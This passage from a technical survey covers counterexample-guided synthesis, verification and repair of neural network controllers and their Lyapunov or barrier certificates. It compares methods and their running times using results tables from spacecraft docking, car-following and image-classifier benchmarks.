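Filtering clearly made success more likely. Its effect on speed is harder to judge because only one unfiltered run succeeded. That run took 10,835 seconds over eight rounds, or about 1,350 seconds per round. Filtered runs averaged about 900 seconds per round on the same square and 1,400 on the next square. The unfiltered certificates follow an earlier method that Mandal and colleagues reimplemented, so the comparison isolates the filter's effect but does not show how their program compares with other tools.

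They also tried two other kinds of proof on the spacecraft. In one, they looked for a property, such as a shrinking distance, that holds over a few consecutive steps, but the craft's manoeuvres near the target kept producing counterexamples. In the other, they divided the state space into cells and recorded which cells the craft could move between, but those moves formed loops even when the craft would dock.

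The number of rounds does not predict the total time well. On the ±2 m square, two three-round runs took 4,199 and 8,322 seconds, while a ten-round run took 10,019. Mandal and colleagues do not separate training time from Marabou's time, so their results do not show how long a verifier call takes.

### Composing certificates

To cover larger squares, they train a chain of controllers, each with its own certificate. The first pair handles a small square. The second pair starts from a larger one, and its goal includes every state that the first certificate has shown to be safe (those where V ≤ β). At run time, the craft uses the outer controller until it enters the inner region, then switches to the inner controller.

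There is less to prove for each new certificate, but its query must also contain the previous certificate, which now defines the goal. Including the regions of all earlier certificates would enlarge the goal further, but Mandal and colleagues decided against this because every stage would add another network to the query.

In the next table, the fastest time is the sum of the fastest run times for each stage. The average time is the sum of the fastest run times for the earlier stages and the average time of the successful runs for the last stage.

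| Start square | Stages | Passed, last stage | Fastest time (s) | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±3 m | 1 | 2 of 5 | 3,650 | 6,645 |
| ±3 m | 2 | 5 of 5 | 8,514 | 9,421 |
| ±4 m | 2 | 5 of 5 | 5,802 | 6,374 |
| ±7 m | 3 | 5 of 5 | 9,158 | 10,171 |
| ±11 m | 5 | 5 of 5 | 20,641 | 27,860 |

On the ±3 m square, two stages took longer than one successful single-stage run, but they were much more reliable. If two in five single-stage runs succeed and each failed run uses its full 12 hours, getting a valid certificate that way takes about 20 hours on average. Two stages take about 3.4 hours, based on the average time for each stage.

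The main result is a certificate for the ±11 m square in 5.7 hours, whereas the attempt to find a single certificate failed at ±4 m in 12 hours. But the 5.7 hours counts only the fastest of five runs at each stage. Running all five in parallel and stopping when the first one passes would use about 29 machine-hours. The average times of the successful runs add up to about 11 hours over the five stages, and three of the five first-stage runs failed.

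### One counterexample per round

Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels (2025), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, add only one state per round. They use a neural controller to help train their barrier function h, a quadratic polynomial, but the verifier searches for a safe input instead of using that controller.

The verifier divides the state space into boxes. At the midpoint of each box, it finds the input that best satisfies the barrier condition, then checks whether the same input works throughout the box, and splits the box if it doesn't. If even the best input fails at a midpoint inside the safe set, that midpoint is the counterexample, and the call ends. A failing call can therefore be short, unlike one in SEEV's loop.

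The method allows for disturbances by adding a margin to the barrier condition. If h changes by at most 2 per unit of distance and a disturbance can move the next state by at most 0.04, the condition must hold with a margin of 0.08. The state then stays inside the safe set under any such disturbance.

The loop took about 8 minutes for a two-variable system with disturbances and 12 minutes for a cart and pole. Shakhesi and colleagues don't report the number of rounds or compare the loop with one that adds several states at a time. Their times also don't show how much computation it takes to verify a neural controller, because the final safety filter doesn't use the network. They left the network out of the check because a controller valid at every state would need many more samples and could slow the verifier.

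### Cheap searches before the formal solver

Marabou supplied every counterexample in the spacecraft loop, so each round needed a full verifier call. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) describes two methods, one of which uses a solver even more heavily. It runs a mixed-integer solver, which handles both continuous and yes-or-no variables, at every training step to find the worst violation, then adjusts the networks to reduce it.

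Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, instead search for counterexamples with gradients and call their mixed-integer verifier "only as a last resort". The search starts from sampled states and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that increases the violation,

V(f(x, π(x))) − V(x).

If a step leaves the permitted region, the search moves the state back to the nearest point inside. Any state where this quantity is positive is a real counterexample, and finding it takes only ordinary network evaluations. If the search finds nothing, it may still have missed a violation.

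Such a search can replace only the verifier calls that would have failed. Suppose K invalid networks come before the first valid one, and the search catches a fraction q of them. If training otherwise goes the same way, the number of calls falls from K + 1 to (1 − q)K + 1. With K = 4 and q = 0.75, it falls from five to two. The last call is still needed, and it may be the slowest, since the verifier has to cover the whole region.

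An incomplete verifier limits the saving further. The mixed-integer method replaces nonlinear dynamics with linear upper and lower bounds, and when a check fails only because those bounds are too loose, there is no counterexample to find.

Wu and colleagues tested their method with parts removed and concluded that both the verifier and the gradient search are critical to its success. On a path-tracking problem, the full method was about ten times as fast as earlier ones, but it also used a different verifier, so the speed-up does not measure the effect of the search alone.

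*Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) extends the same idea to systems whose equations are partly unknown. The method first estimates the dynamics from recorded data, then trains a controller and a Lyapunov function. Training alternates with low-compute searches for violations, and the solver dReal runs only after these searches find no more.

They propose three kinds of search. The first follows gradients, as above. The second trains a network to generate states with large violations. The third, particle swarm optimisation, moves a group of candidate states towards the worst violations it has found so far. It needs no gradients, which helps where a tanh neuron is nearly flat. The searches focus particularly on the edge of a small ball around the target, which dReal skips because it performs poorly there. In their examples, 30% of the starting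 points lie near that edge.

If dReal still finds a fault, it returns a small box of states. Hu and colleagues sample states around this box and keep only those that violate the training conditions, but Mandal and colleagues add neighbouring states without checking them for violations.

All three examples, a chaotic system, a magnetic levitation device and a pendulum with noisy data, passed dReal. None used the generator network, and only the levitation example used the particle swarm. Hu and colleagues do not report running times, the number of dReal calls, or results without the searches, so their work does not show that the searches saved any calls.

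Their proof also has a weak point inside the small ball, where a separate calculation needs an upper bound on the curvature of the dynamics. They estimate this bound from samples, which can miss the maximum. In the levitation example, the calculation would fail if the true maximum curvature were more than about 1.5 times the estimate.

### Lyapunov functions with built-in structure

*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) gives the most detailed round counts. It keeps the gradient search of Wu and colleagues but changes the form of the Lyapunov function V. An ordinary network can be negative in places, so the verifier has to check both that V is positive and that it decreases. Some structured networks are positive by design, so the verifier only has to check that V decreases.

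The most successful of these, the PLNet, has the form

V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖²,

where G is a network that changes the distance between any two states by a factor between μ and ν. With μ = 0.5 and ν = 2, V must lie between 0.125 and 2 times the squared distance from the target.

The controller first learns to imitate a standard linear controller, and V then trains alone for 500 epochs. Each round then trains both networks for 500 epochs, with a gradient search every ten epochs, and ends with a verifier call. The verifier divides the region into cells and solves a mixed-integer problem for each, with yes-or-no variables only for the undecided neurons. As in Wu and colleagues' method, the verifier skips a small area around the target, so it does not prove convergence to the exact target state.

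The table gives averages over five runs per entry. The total time includes a final step that enlarges the certified region.

| Lyapunov function | Pendulum, rounds | Pendulum, total (s) | Path tracking, rounds | Path tracking, total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 5.4 | 243 | 5.4 | 135 |
| Ordinary network made positive | 9.4 | 274 | 7.2 | 141 |
| Convex network made positive | 5.4 | 239 | 3.4 | 107 |
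| PLNet | 1.0 | 259 | 1.4 | 156 |
| Fixed quadratic | 1.0 | 159 | 1.0 | 73 |

The PLNet needed far fewer verifier calls than an ordinary network but took slightly longer overall, partly because it trains slowly. On the pendulum, 500 epochs of training V alone took 36 seconds for the PLNet and 7 for the ordinary network. If each joint round needed the same training time, verification took about 21 seconds in total for the PLNet and 53 for the ordinary network. This estimate ignores controller training time, and including it would narrow the gap.

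An ordinary network with extra terms that make it positive needed more rounds than one without them, so dropping the positivity check did not reduce the rounds by itself. The PLNet's advantage probably comes from the limits it places on the shape of V. The PLNet's main benefit is a larger certified region, which before the final enlargement was 3.3 times the size of the ordinary network's on the pendulum and 1.4 times on path tracking. The fixed quadratic, which leaves only the controller to train, was the fastest on both problems, and after enlargement it also had the largest region on path tracking.

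All of these experiments used the gradient search. The PLNet needed only one round on the pendulum, so the verifier never found a violation that the search had missed, but without a run that omits the search, we can't tell how many verifier calls it saved. Among these loops, only Wu and colleagues report a test without the search. The ordinary network took 5.4 rounds, so several verifier calls can still fail even with the search.

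Ledesma Martin and Pauli also varied ν, which limits how steep V can be, in an experiment that bears directly on how long a verifier call takes. They did one run per value. On the pendulum, the joint phase took 74 seconds at ν = 2 and 162 seconds at ν = 16. Both runs needed one round with the same number of epochs, so most of the difference probably came from the verifier. On path tracking, the time barely changed between ν = 2 and ν = 8, but at ν = 16 it rose from 50 to 867 seconds, with two rounds instead of one. Too tight a limit can also lengthen the joint phase. At ν = 1, the pendulum needed three rounds and 166 seconds.

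## When retraining does not end, and repair without retraining

Half of the runs with counterexamples in *SEEV* reached their limit of 50 epochs without producing a valid barrier function. It is unclear whether those runs would have eventually succeeded or continued forever. Two newer methods avoid this problem by restricting what a repair may change. One retrains only the last layer of the barrier function, and the other replaces a controller's action in individual parts of the state space.

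### How a loop can run forever

Most weights in a network affect its output at many states, so correcting the output at one state can make it wrong at another. Take the diamond function with an adjustable constant, b(x) = c − |x₁| − |x₂|, starting with c = 1. Suppose the system may start at (1.05, 0) and must never reach (0, 1.04). The starting state is a counterexample because b = −0.05 there. Raising c to 1.1 fixes this, but it moves all four corners outwards and raises b at the forbidden state to 0.06. Lowering c enough to exclude the forbidden state brings back the first fault. A loop that adjusts only c can never satisfy both conditions, although b(x) = 1 − 0.9|x₁| − |x₂| does.

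Keeping old counterexamples in the training data prevents this back-and-forth if each round of training corrects all of them. Even then, the loop may not end. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) gives an example with a single parameter θ. The model computes θ − x for inputs x between 0 and 1, and its output must never be negative, so θ has to be at least 1. Each round picks the θ closest to zero that corrects every counterexample found so far.

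At θ = 0, every positive x is a counterexample. If the verifier returns x = 1/6, θ becomes 1/6. If it then returns 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, θ approaches 1/2 and never gets near 1. A verifier that returned the worst violation, x = 1, would end the loop after one correction.

A verifier that stops at the first counterexample therefore can't guarantee termination, even for a linear model. Boetius and colleagues prove that if the verifier returns the worst violation in every round, the loop ends for linear models and single ReLU neurons, provided the specification is linear and the inputs are bounded. This is because the verifier can always find a worst violation at a corner of the input region, there are finitely many corners, and a corrected corner cannot fail again. In a network with several layers, the worst violation may lie anywhere in the region and can move after every update. For such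 networks, the loop can run forever if the inputs are unbounded. Boetius and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove termination for bounded inputs, the usual case in control.

They also repaired networks for tasks such as digit recognition and aircraft collision avoidance. On these two tasks, searching for the worst violation often reduced the number of rounds, but stopping at the first counterexample usually took less total time. Some repairs failed because they ran out of time or could not correct the known counterexamples, but none ran for the very high number of rounds that would suggest an endless loop. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) also notes that such loops have worked in practice without a termination guarantee.

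### A car controller that still failed after new training

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, checked a network that drives a car behind another on a single lane. At each step the network chooses whether to brake, hold speed or accelerate. They used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, to prove that the car never hits the one in front if every action follows a certain rule. Roughly, the rule is that the car must still be able to stop in time if the car in front brakes as hard as possible.

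A separate verifier, NCubeV, then checked whether the network follows the rule at every state where a crash is still avoidable. The check took 3.6 hours for the first network and found 14,917 regions containing counterexamples. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car in front braked hard. Prebet and colleagues partly blame the training simulator, in which other cars rarely braked hard and the car's own brakes always had full force.

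They changed the training so that other cars made emergency stops more often and 80% of the runs began in states where a crash was avoidable. They also assumed a fixed braking force and cut the network to two layers of 16 neurons because verification time grows exponentially with size. The new network had no crashes in 1,000 simulations with a braking car in front. Verification still took 1.9 hours and returned 11,059 counterexample regions. Simulations from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with hard braking.

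The two region counts are not directly comparable, because the first check covered two cars and the second covered up to five. The times are for listing every counterexample region, which often takes NCubeV longer than proving that a network is safe. Prebet and colleagues trained a new network in a revised simulator and did not add the counterexamples to its training data, so this was not an automatic counterexample loop. The case is still a warning about retraining, because a network that looked perfect in simulation had thousands of unsafe regions left.

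They also tried leaving the first network unchanged and adding a monitor that replaces any action breaking the rule. In runs where the car in front braked, crashes fell from 996 in 1,000 to none. The monitor has to check the rule at every step while the car is driving.

### Retraining only the last layer

Chen, Molu and Fazlyab (2024), in *Verification-Aided Learning of Neural Network Barrier Functions with Termination Guarantees*, keep the controller fixed and repair only its barrier function B. Time is discrete, and f(x) is the state that follows x. Their sign convention is the reverse of the one used for b, so B must be at most zero at starting states and positive at unsafe ones. At every state in the region under study, it must also satisfy

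B(f(x)) ≤ γB(x)

for some fixed γ ≥ 0. If B(x) is at most zero, so is B(f(x)), and the system cannot step into an unsafe state.

The method first trains the whole network in the usual way. The result has the form B(x) = c·φ(x) + d, where φ(x) is the vector of outputs from the last hidden layer, and c and d are the weights and bias of the final layer. If verification fails, the method freezes φ and γ and adjusts only c and d.

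This makes every condition linear. Suppose φ(x) = (2, 1) at some state, φ(f(x)) = (2, 3) at the next, and γ = 0.5. The condition is then

2c₁ + 3c₂ + d ≤ 0.5(2c₁ + c₂ + d),

which simplifies to c₁ + 2.5c₂ + 0.5d ≤ 0. Each state makes a flat cut through the space of possible last layers and rules out everything on one side. The layers that survive all the cuts form a convex set, so any weighted average of two valid layers is also valid.

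The problem is convex only because φ, γ and the controller are fixed. If φ could change, the condition would contain products of weights from different layers, and if γ could change, the condition would contain products of γ with the unknown c and d. Changing the controller would change f(x), and φ depends on f(x) nonlinearly, so the method can't train a controller together with its certificate.

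There are infinitely many states and so infinitely many cuts, but the search needs only the cuts that come from counterexamples. In each round it tries the last layer at the analytic centre of the remaining set, the point where the product of the margins to all the cuts is largest. This point is near the middle of the set, so if the verifier finds a counterexample, the new cut removes that layer and a large part of the set.

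Trying the midpoint of the remaining range would also make the loop end in the one-parameter example of Boetius and colleagues, whichever counterexample the verifier returns. If θ can lie between 0 and 1.5, the search starts at 0.75. Any counterexample x is then above 0.75, and the next θ is at least halfway from x to 1.5, so it is above 1.125 and therefore valid.

Chen and colleagues prove that the search finds a valid last layer after a number of rounds of order

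(m(M + 1))² / ε²,

where M is the number of inputs to the last layer and m is the number of its outputs. There can be several outputs because B may consist of several functions that jointly prove safety, in which case γ becomes a matrix. The theorem assumes that the set of valid last layers contains a ball of radius ε > 0. It also relies on a complete verifier.

The bound is too large to be a useful time estimate. The two barrier networks in the experiments have 55 and 210 parameters in their last layers. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 300,000 rounds for the first and 4.4 million for the second, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. In each round the verifier may have to solve 2m + 1 optimisation problems, which is 11 for the first network and 21 for the second.

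The guarantee also depends on φ, which comes from ordinary training. If no valid last layer exists for that φ, the counterexamples may eventually rule out every candidate, which proves that the frozen layers cannot work with the chosen γ. The method then goes back to retraining the whole network, and this outer loop is not guaranteed to terminate. The theorem also does not cover a φ whose set of valid last layers contains no ball, as when there is only a single isolated solution.

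Freezing φ could also make verification faster, although Chen and colleagues do not explore this. The last layer contains no ReLU neurons, so the activation regions stay the same between rounds, and only the safety boundary moves through them. A verifier could compute bounds on the hidden neurons once and reuse them in every round.

The table compares the full method with the same loop minus the last-layer step. Each entry covers eight random seeds, with a two-hour limit per run. The double integrator is a point mass that the controller accelerates along a line.

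| System | Verifier | Passed, with last-layer step | Passed, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | Mixed-integer | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Double integrator | alpha-beta-CROWN | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Six-variable quadrotor | Mixed-integer | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Six-variable quadrotor | alpha-beta-CROWN | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

Overall, 23 of 32 runs passed with the last-layer step, compared with 13 of 32 without it, and the average running time was also lower with the step. The choice of verifier mattered at least as much on the quadrotor, where the ordinary loop passed every time with the mixed-integer verifier but only once with alpha-beta-CROWN. Chen and colleagues found that the version of alpha-beta-CROWN available at the time was inefficient at producing counterexamples, and they used a smaller region for it on the double integrator.

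### Changing the action only where it is needed

Retraining the certificate cannot help if the controller itself is unsafe. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, which repairs the controller without retraining it. ReachECO works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of box-shaped cells and apply one fixed action in each.

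One method of repair without retraining uses Differentiable Weightless Controllers, which are networks built from small lookup tables instead of weighted sums. Gradient descent can train these networks, and the result is an exact digital circuit. A repair adds a small circuit that corrects the action in the chosen cells and leaves it unchanged elsewhere.

ReachECO starts with forward reachability analysis, which follows sets of states instead of single trajectories. It covers the starting states with boxes, each inside one cell, so the controller's action is the same throughout a box. For each box, it then computes a second box that is certain to contain every possible next state, and a third that contains every state on the way there. If the box of next states crosses into other cells, ReachECO splits it and repeats the step for each part. The controller is safe forever if the reachable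 set stops growing without touching an unsafe state.

When a box can reach an unsafe state, ReachECO looks for another action for that box. By then it may be too late to avoid the danger, so the search may have to go back several steps. For example, in one benchmark a car approaches a slower one. The controller acts every 0.1 seconds, and braking can reduce the closing speed by up to 100 m/s per second. Suppose the gap is 10 metres, the closing speed is 40 m/s, and the controller never brakes. The gap shrinks to 6 metres, then to 2, and the cars collide during the third step.

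| Where braking begins | Closing speed | Result of full braking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 40 m/s | Collision after 0.05 s |
| 6 m | 40 m/s | Collision after 0.2 s |
| 10 m | 40 m/s | Stops with 2 m left |

The search begins at 2 metres, where it looks for an action that is safe for one step and finds none. It goes back to 6 metres and looks for two safe steps, but this also fails. At 10 metres, braking is safe for all three steps. ReachECO works with boxes instead of single states, so one action can lead to several boxes, and the search must find a safe action for each of them.

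Each successful search produces a constraint that lists the safe actions it found in the cells along the way. Two constraints may conflict, for example if one requires a left turn in a cell and the other requires a right turn there. ReachECO gives all the constraints to a solver, which looks for one action per cell that satisfies every constraint, choosing actions close to the original ones where possible. If there is no solution, ReachECO goes further back in time for some of the conflicting constraints, so that the system can avoid the cell where they conflict or enter it in a different state. After a repair, it repeats the forward analysis from the earliest step that the change could affect.

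### What ReachECO guarantees

Kresse and colleagues prove three properties. One is soundness, which means that any controller ReachECO certifies is safe for the stated number of steps, or forever if the reachable set stopped growing. Soundness holds only if the computed boxes contain every state the real system could reach.

Termination requires a finite number of cells, actions, starting boxes and time steps, and a solver that always finds a joint solution when one exists. The main idea of the proof is that each new constraint rules out the controller that just failed, and there are only finitely many controllers to try. As with the last-layer method, that number is too large to give a useful estimate of the running time. One benchmark has 40,000 cells, and each cell can keep its original action or take one of eight replacements, so there are up to 9^40,000 controllers.

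ReachECO can terminate without producing a repair. It returns "unknown" if it cannot find a safe continuation from the starting states, or if the constraints that begin there contradict each other.

ReachECO's completeness guarantee covers some of these cases. If the search tries every available action, and some controller with the same cells would pass the verifier's checks from every starting box, ReachECO finds a certified controller. If the verifier's boxes are too loose, however, its checks may reject a safe controller. Trying every action also takes a lot of computation, so the experiments use small sets of actions, and the guarantee then covers only repairs that the search can reach with those actions.

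### Results on three benchmarks

ReachECO produced a certified controller in every case. The car-following figures are averages over five controllers, for which the only requirement given to ReachECO was that the cars must not collide.

| Benchmark | State variables | Controllers certified | Time for repair and verification | Cells changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 2 | 5 of 5 | 19 s | 153 |
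| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 3 of 3 | 15 to 65 min | 0, 5 and 3,309 |
| Car among obstacles | 4 | 1 of 1 | 42 s | 39 |

Before repair, the car-following controllers crashed in 12% to 33% of simulations. Kresse and colleagues compared ReachECO with retraining on this problem, and gave both methods the exact set of states from which a crash is unavoidable. ReachECO took 2 seconds on average and changed the controller's output at 8% of states. A counterexample loop that retrained the same kind of controller took 25 seconds and changed the output at 97% of states, with an average change nine times as large. This is evidence that retraining can alter a controller almost everywhere to fix faults in a few places. Even so, all five retrained controllers passed verification.

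Retraining ReLU controllers for the same problem took 1,760 seconds on average, but with a different verifier as well as a different type of network. The method of repair therefore accounts for only part of the gap between 1,760 seconds and 2 seconds. Controllers with fixed cells are quicker to verify however they are repaired, because the verifier does not have to bound any neurons.

Knowing which states are already lost makes the search much faster. In a smaller version of the car-following problem, with starting distances up to 30 metres, ReachECO took 163 seconds without this information, 29 seconds when it learned the lost states during the search, and 3 seconds when it was given the exact set at the start.

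Mandal and colleagues used the same spacecraft dynamics as the docking benchmark, and their Lyapunov barrier certificates covered starting positions up to 11 metres from the target along each axis. ReachECO certified controllers for starting positions between 70 and 120 metres away along each axis. The controllers and starting speeds differ, so the times are not comparable. Before repair, the controller with 3,309 changed cells was safe in only 76% of simulations from the starting region, yet the repair changed less than a thousandth of a percent of its cells.

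Before repair, the car among obstacles had no failures in 1,000 simulations, but the verifier found a possible collision after three steps. Simulated cars almost never visited some of the cells that ReachECO changed. The simulations may have missed a rare danger there, or the verifier's boxes may have been too loose.

### The price of guaranteed termination

Chen and colleagues keep continuous weights but make the problem convex, while ReachECO chooses from a finite set of controllers. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to prefer finite choices. It considers whether changing at most k parameters can make a network meet its specification. If the new values must come from a finite grid, the problem is in the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, which roughly means guessing a repair and then checking that no input breaks it. For arbitrary real values,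 the paper shows only that the problem is in ∃∀ℝ, a larger class. Many repair tools mix the two problems by searching over continuous values and then rounding them.

The last-layer method works with most types of network, since most end in a linear layer. However, nobody can tell in advance whether the frozen layers allow a valid solution. ReachECO's main conditions are easy to check, but they exclude ordinary ReLU controllers, which have no fixed cells. Each added variable also multiplies the number of grid cells. The docking controllers have about 690 million cells for four variables, and the same resolution with six would give about 18 trillion. ReachECO only examines cells that the system can reach, but Kresse and colleagues still call higher-dimensional systems the most important remaining challenge.

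When ordinary retraining usually succeeds, a termination guarantee may not justify restricting the controller. The guarantee is more useful when retraining keeps failing, because a designer who has proof that no valid last layer exists knows to change the earlier layers, and a timeout doesn't provide that information. Chen and colleagues get some of this benefit while losing little flexibility, because they restrict the search only after ordinary training has failed.

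## Training for fewer undecided neurons

The repair methods make a network more likely to pass verification, but they are not designed to make each verifier call faster. For many general-purpose verifiers, a call is slow because the network has many undecided neurons, whose computed ranges include both positive and negative values. Researchers working on image classifiers have tried to reduce the number of these neurons during training.

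### Branching on a neuron

Branch and bound can split the set of inputs, as in the earlier examples, or split on a neuron. To split on a neuron, the verifier solves one subproblem with the neuron on and another with it off. Splitting on neurons suits inputs with hundreds of dimensions, such as images, where halving the range of one pixel achieves very little.

Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z ranges from −0.2 to 0.3. ReLU(z) has a kink at zero, so bound propagation replaces it with linear bounds. The usual upper bound is the line joining the two ends of the graph, 0.6(z + 0.2). At z = 0 the neuron's true output is 0, but the upper bound is 0.12. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer. If the final bound is too loose to prove the property, the verifier can split the neuron's range at zero, which makes the neuron exactly linear in each part.

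If the verifier has to split all U undecided neurons, it produces 2ᵁ subproblems, which is over a billion for thirty neurons. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) gives this as the worst case for any exact verifier that treats each on/off combination separately. Each neuron decided in advance halves the worst-case number of subproblems.

In practice, the search usually ends well before the verifier has split every neuron, because many subproblems pass earlier. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) also points out that a neuron can become decided on part of the input set. For example, if one neuron computes x₁ and another computes x₁ − 0.5, the second is off wherever the first is off.

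Training can stop the example neuron from being undecided by changing its bias. Adding 0.25 shifts its range to [0.05, 0.55], so it is always on and the verifier never needs to split it. Subtracting 0.25 would shift the range to [−0.45, 0.05], which still includes both negative and positive values, so the neuron would remain undecided.

The change alters the network's function. The next layer can subtract the extra 0.25, but the neuron now passes on the negative values it used to cut off, so its contribution at the bottom of the old range changes from 0 to −0.2. The network has lost a kink, and training has to find kinks that can be removed without much harm.

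### The ReLU-stability loss

The idea of training for this goes back to Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. For each neuron with lower bound l and upper bound u, they add a smooth loss term that favours bounds of the same sign,

−tanh(1 + u·l).

For the range −0.2 to 0.3, the bias shift lowers the loss from −0.735 to −0.773, so training favours the shift. The bounds come from interval arithmetic, so the loss covers every undecided neuron and some decided ones whose computed range is too wide.

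Xiao and colleagues tested the loss on classifiers for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For each test image, the verifier had 120 seconds to prove that changing every pixel by up to ε cannot change the predicted class. It solved a mixed-integer program with one yes-or-no variable per undecided neuron.

| Images | ε | Undecided, without loss | Undecided, with loss | Solve time, without (s) | Solve time, with (s) | Accuracy, without | Accuracy, with |
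|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 278 | 101 | 6.43 | 0.49 | 98.94% | 98.68% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 198 | 108 | 9.41 | 1.13 | 98.40% | 98.10% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 161 | 102 | 11.80 | 2.78 | 97.75% | 97.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 360 | 234 | 21.75 | 13.50 | 64.64% | 61.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 666 | 54 | 82.91 | 22.33 | 50.69% | 40.45% |

On MNIST, the loss made solving 4 to 13 times as fast and lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On CIFAR-10, the speedup was smaller, and at ε = 8/255 accuracy fell by ten percentage points.

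These times exclude the step in which the verifier computes bounds and sets up the program. For MNIST at ε = 0.1, that step took 9.6 seconds without the loss and 5.0 with it. With that step included, the total time fell from 16.0 to 5.5 seconds, a speedup of about 3 times rather than 13.

Other methods had already made the networks trained without the stability loss easier to verify. With adversarial training alone, which uses images altered to cause mistakes, the MNIST network at ε = 0.1 had 1,518 undecided neurons. Adding a standard penalty on the absolute size of the weights reduced this to 505, and also removing rarely useful ReLUs reduced it to 278. These simpler methods removed many more undecided neurons than the stability loss did.

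The number of undecided neurons is only a rough guide to solve time. The CIFAR-10 network, with 54 undecided neurons, took 22 seconds per image, while an MNIST network with 101 took half a second. Deciding 177 more neurons on MNIST reduced the worst case by a factor of 2¹⁷⁷ but the measured solve time by a factor of only 13.

*Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) proposes a variant based on the slope of the upper line, s = u/(u − l), which is 0.6 for the example neuron. The loss 1 − tanh(2(1 − s)²) is smallest when s is near zero, so it favours neurons that are almost always off.

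### Neuron behaviour consistency

In *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compare each neuron's state at an image x with its state at a nearby image x′, instead of using bounds during training. A neuron scores 1 if its weighted sum has the same sign at both images and 0 otherwise. Training aims to raise the neurons' total score at the nearby image where that total is lowest.

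Training uses a smooth substitute for this score. For each hidden layer, Liu and colleagues collect the neurons' sums at x into a vector v and those at x′ into a vector v′, and compute the cosine of the angle between them. The overall agreement is

S(x, x′) = Σ cos(v, v′)/γ − KL,

where the sum runs over the hidden layers and KL measures how far the network's predicted class probabilities differ between x and x′. The divisor γ is 2 for the smallest layer, 4 for the next smallest, and so on. Small layers therefore count most, and large ones keep more freedom to represent complex features.

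Each training step picks a random x′ within ε of x, then takes ten gradient steps that change x′ to lower the agreement S(x, x′) while keeping it within ε of x. The network is then trained on the ordinary classification loss minus β·S(x, x′), where β sets the strength of the penalty.

The cosine can be a poor proxy for matching signs. If a layer's sums change from (3, 0.1) to (3, −0.1), one neuron switches off, yet the cosine is 0.998. If they change from (1, 1) to (3, 0.2), neither neuron switches, but the cosine is only 0.75. The search also tries only some neighbours, and the verifier's bounds may be loose, so a neuron that looked consistent throughout training can still be undecided when verification begins.

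Liu and colleagues trained convolutional networks with between 165,000 and 2.5 million parameters on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. They used alpha-beta-CROWN as the verifier, and their baselines were the ReLU-stability loss and two forms of adversarial training, Madry and TRADES.

The effect is clearest on the largest MNIST network, which has about 48,000 ReLU neurons. At ε = 0.2, training with the new method let the verifier decide 69% of the neurons in advance, compared with 17% for the best baseline, and prove 46% of the images safe, compared with 2%. Accuracy was 99.0%, compared with 99.1% to 99.3% for the baselines. At ε = 0.3, the verifier could still decide 53% of the neurons with the new method, but almost none with the baselines. Roughly 23,000 neurons remained undecided even with the new method, and the verifier could not prove any image safe for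 any of the networks within 120 seconds.

Liu and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 450%. That figure matches the result for a medium-sized MNIST network at ε = 0.2, where the average time was 8.7 seconds with their method and 39.1 seconds with the ReLU-stability loss.

On CIFAR-10, however, their networks were the least accurate with default settings, by four to six points. A less accurate network may be easier to verify because it computes something simpler, so Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned networks to nearly equal accuracy. The times below exclude images for which the verifier found a counterexample, and a timeout counts as about 180 seconds.

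| Parameters | Training | Accuracy | Neurons decided | Images proved | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165,000 | ReLU-stability loss | 69.3% | 60.9% | 44.5% | 44.4 |
| 165,000 | Behaviour consistency | 69.0% | 77.6% | 46.0% | 37.8 |
| 338,000 | ReLU-stability loss | 74.4% | 49.4% | 41.5% | 77.1 |
| 338,000 | Behaviour consistency | 74.0% | 56.8% | 45.5% | 55.0 |
| 2.5 million | ReLU-stability loss | 78.0% | 21.9% | 2.5% | 176.8 |
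| 2.5 million | Behaviour consistency | 77.0% | 80.1% | 25.6% | 126.2 |

At similar accuracy, verification took 15% to 29% less time than with the ReLU-stability loss, although the time limit makes the reduction on the largest network look smaller than it was. That network's 77% accuracy was below the 84.2% it reached with ordinary training. When Liu and colleagues tuned their method to stay within a percentage point of 84.2%, the verifier could decide only 5.6% of the neurons and proved 1% of the images.

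A test on the smallest CIFAR-10 network shows the same trade-off as β increases.

| β | Accuracy | Neurons decided | Images proved | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.0% | 4.8% | 0% | 180 |
| 1 | 72.2% | 42.1% | 22% | 96.1 |
| 3 | 70.0% | 60.9% | 34% | 71.0 |
| 6 | 67.1% | 71.8% | 32% | 42.9 |
| 9 | 66.0% | 74.3% | 32% | 34.4 |
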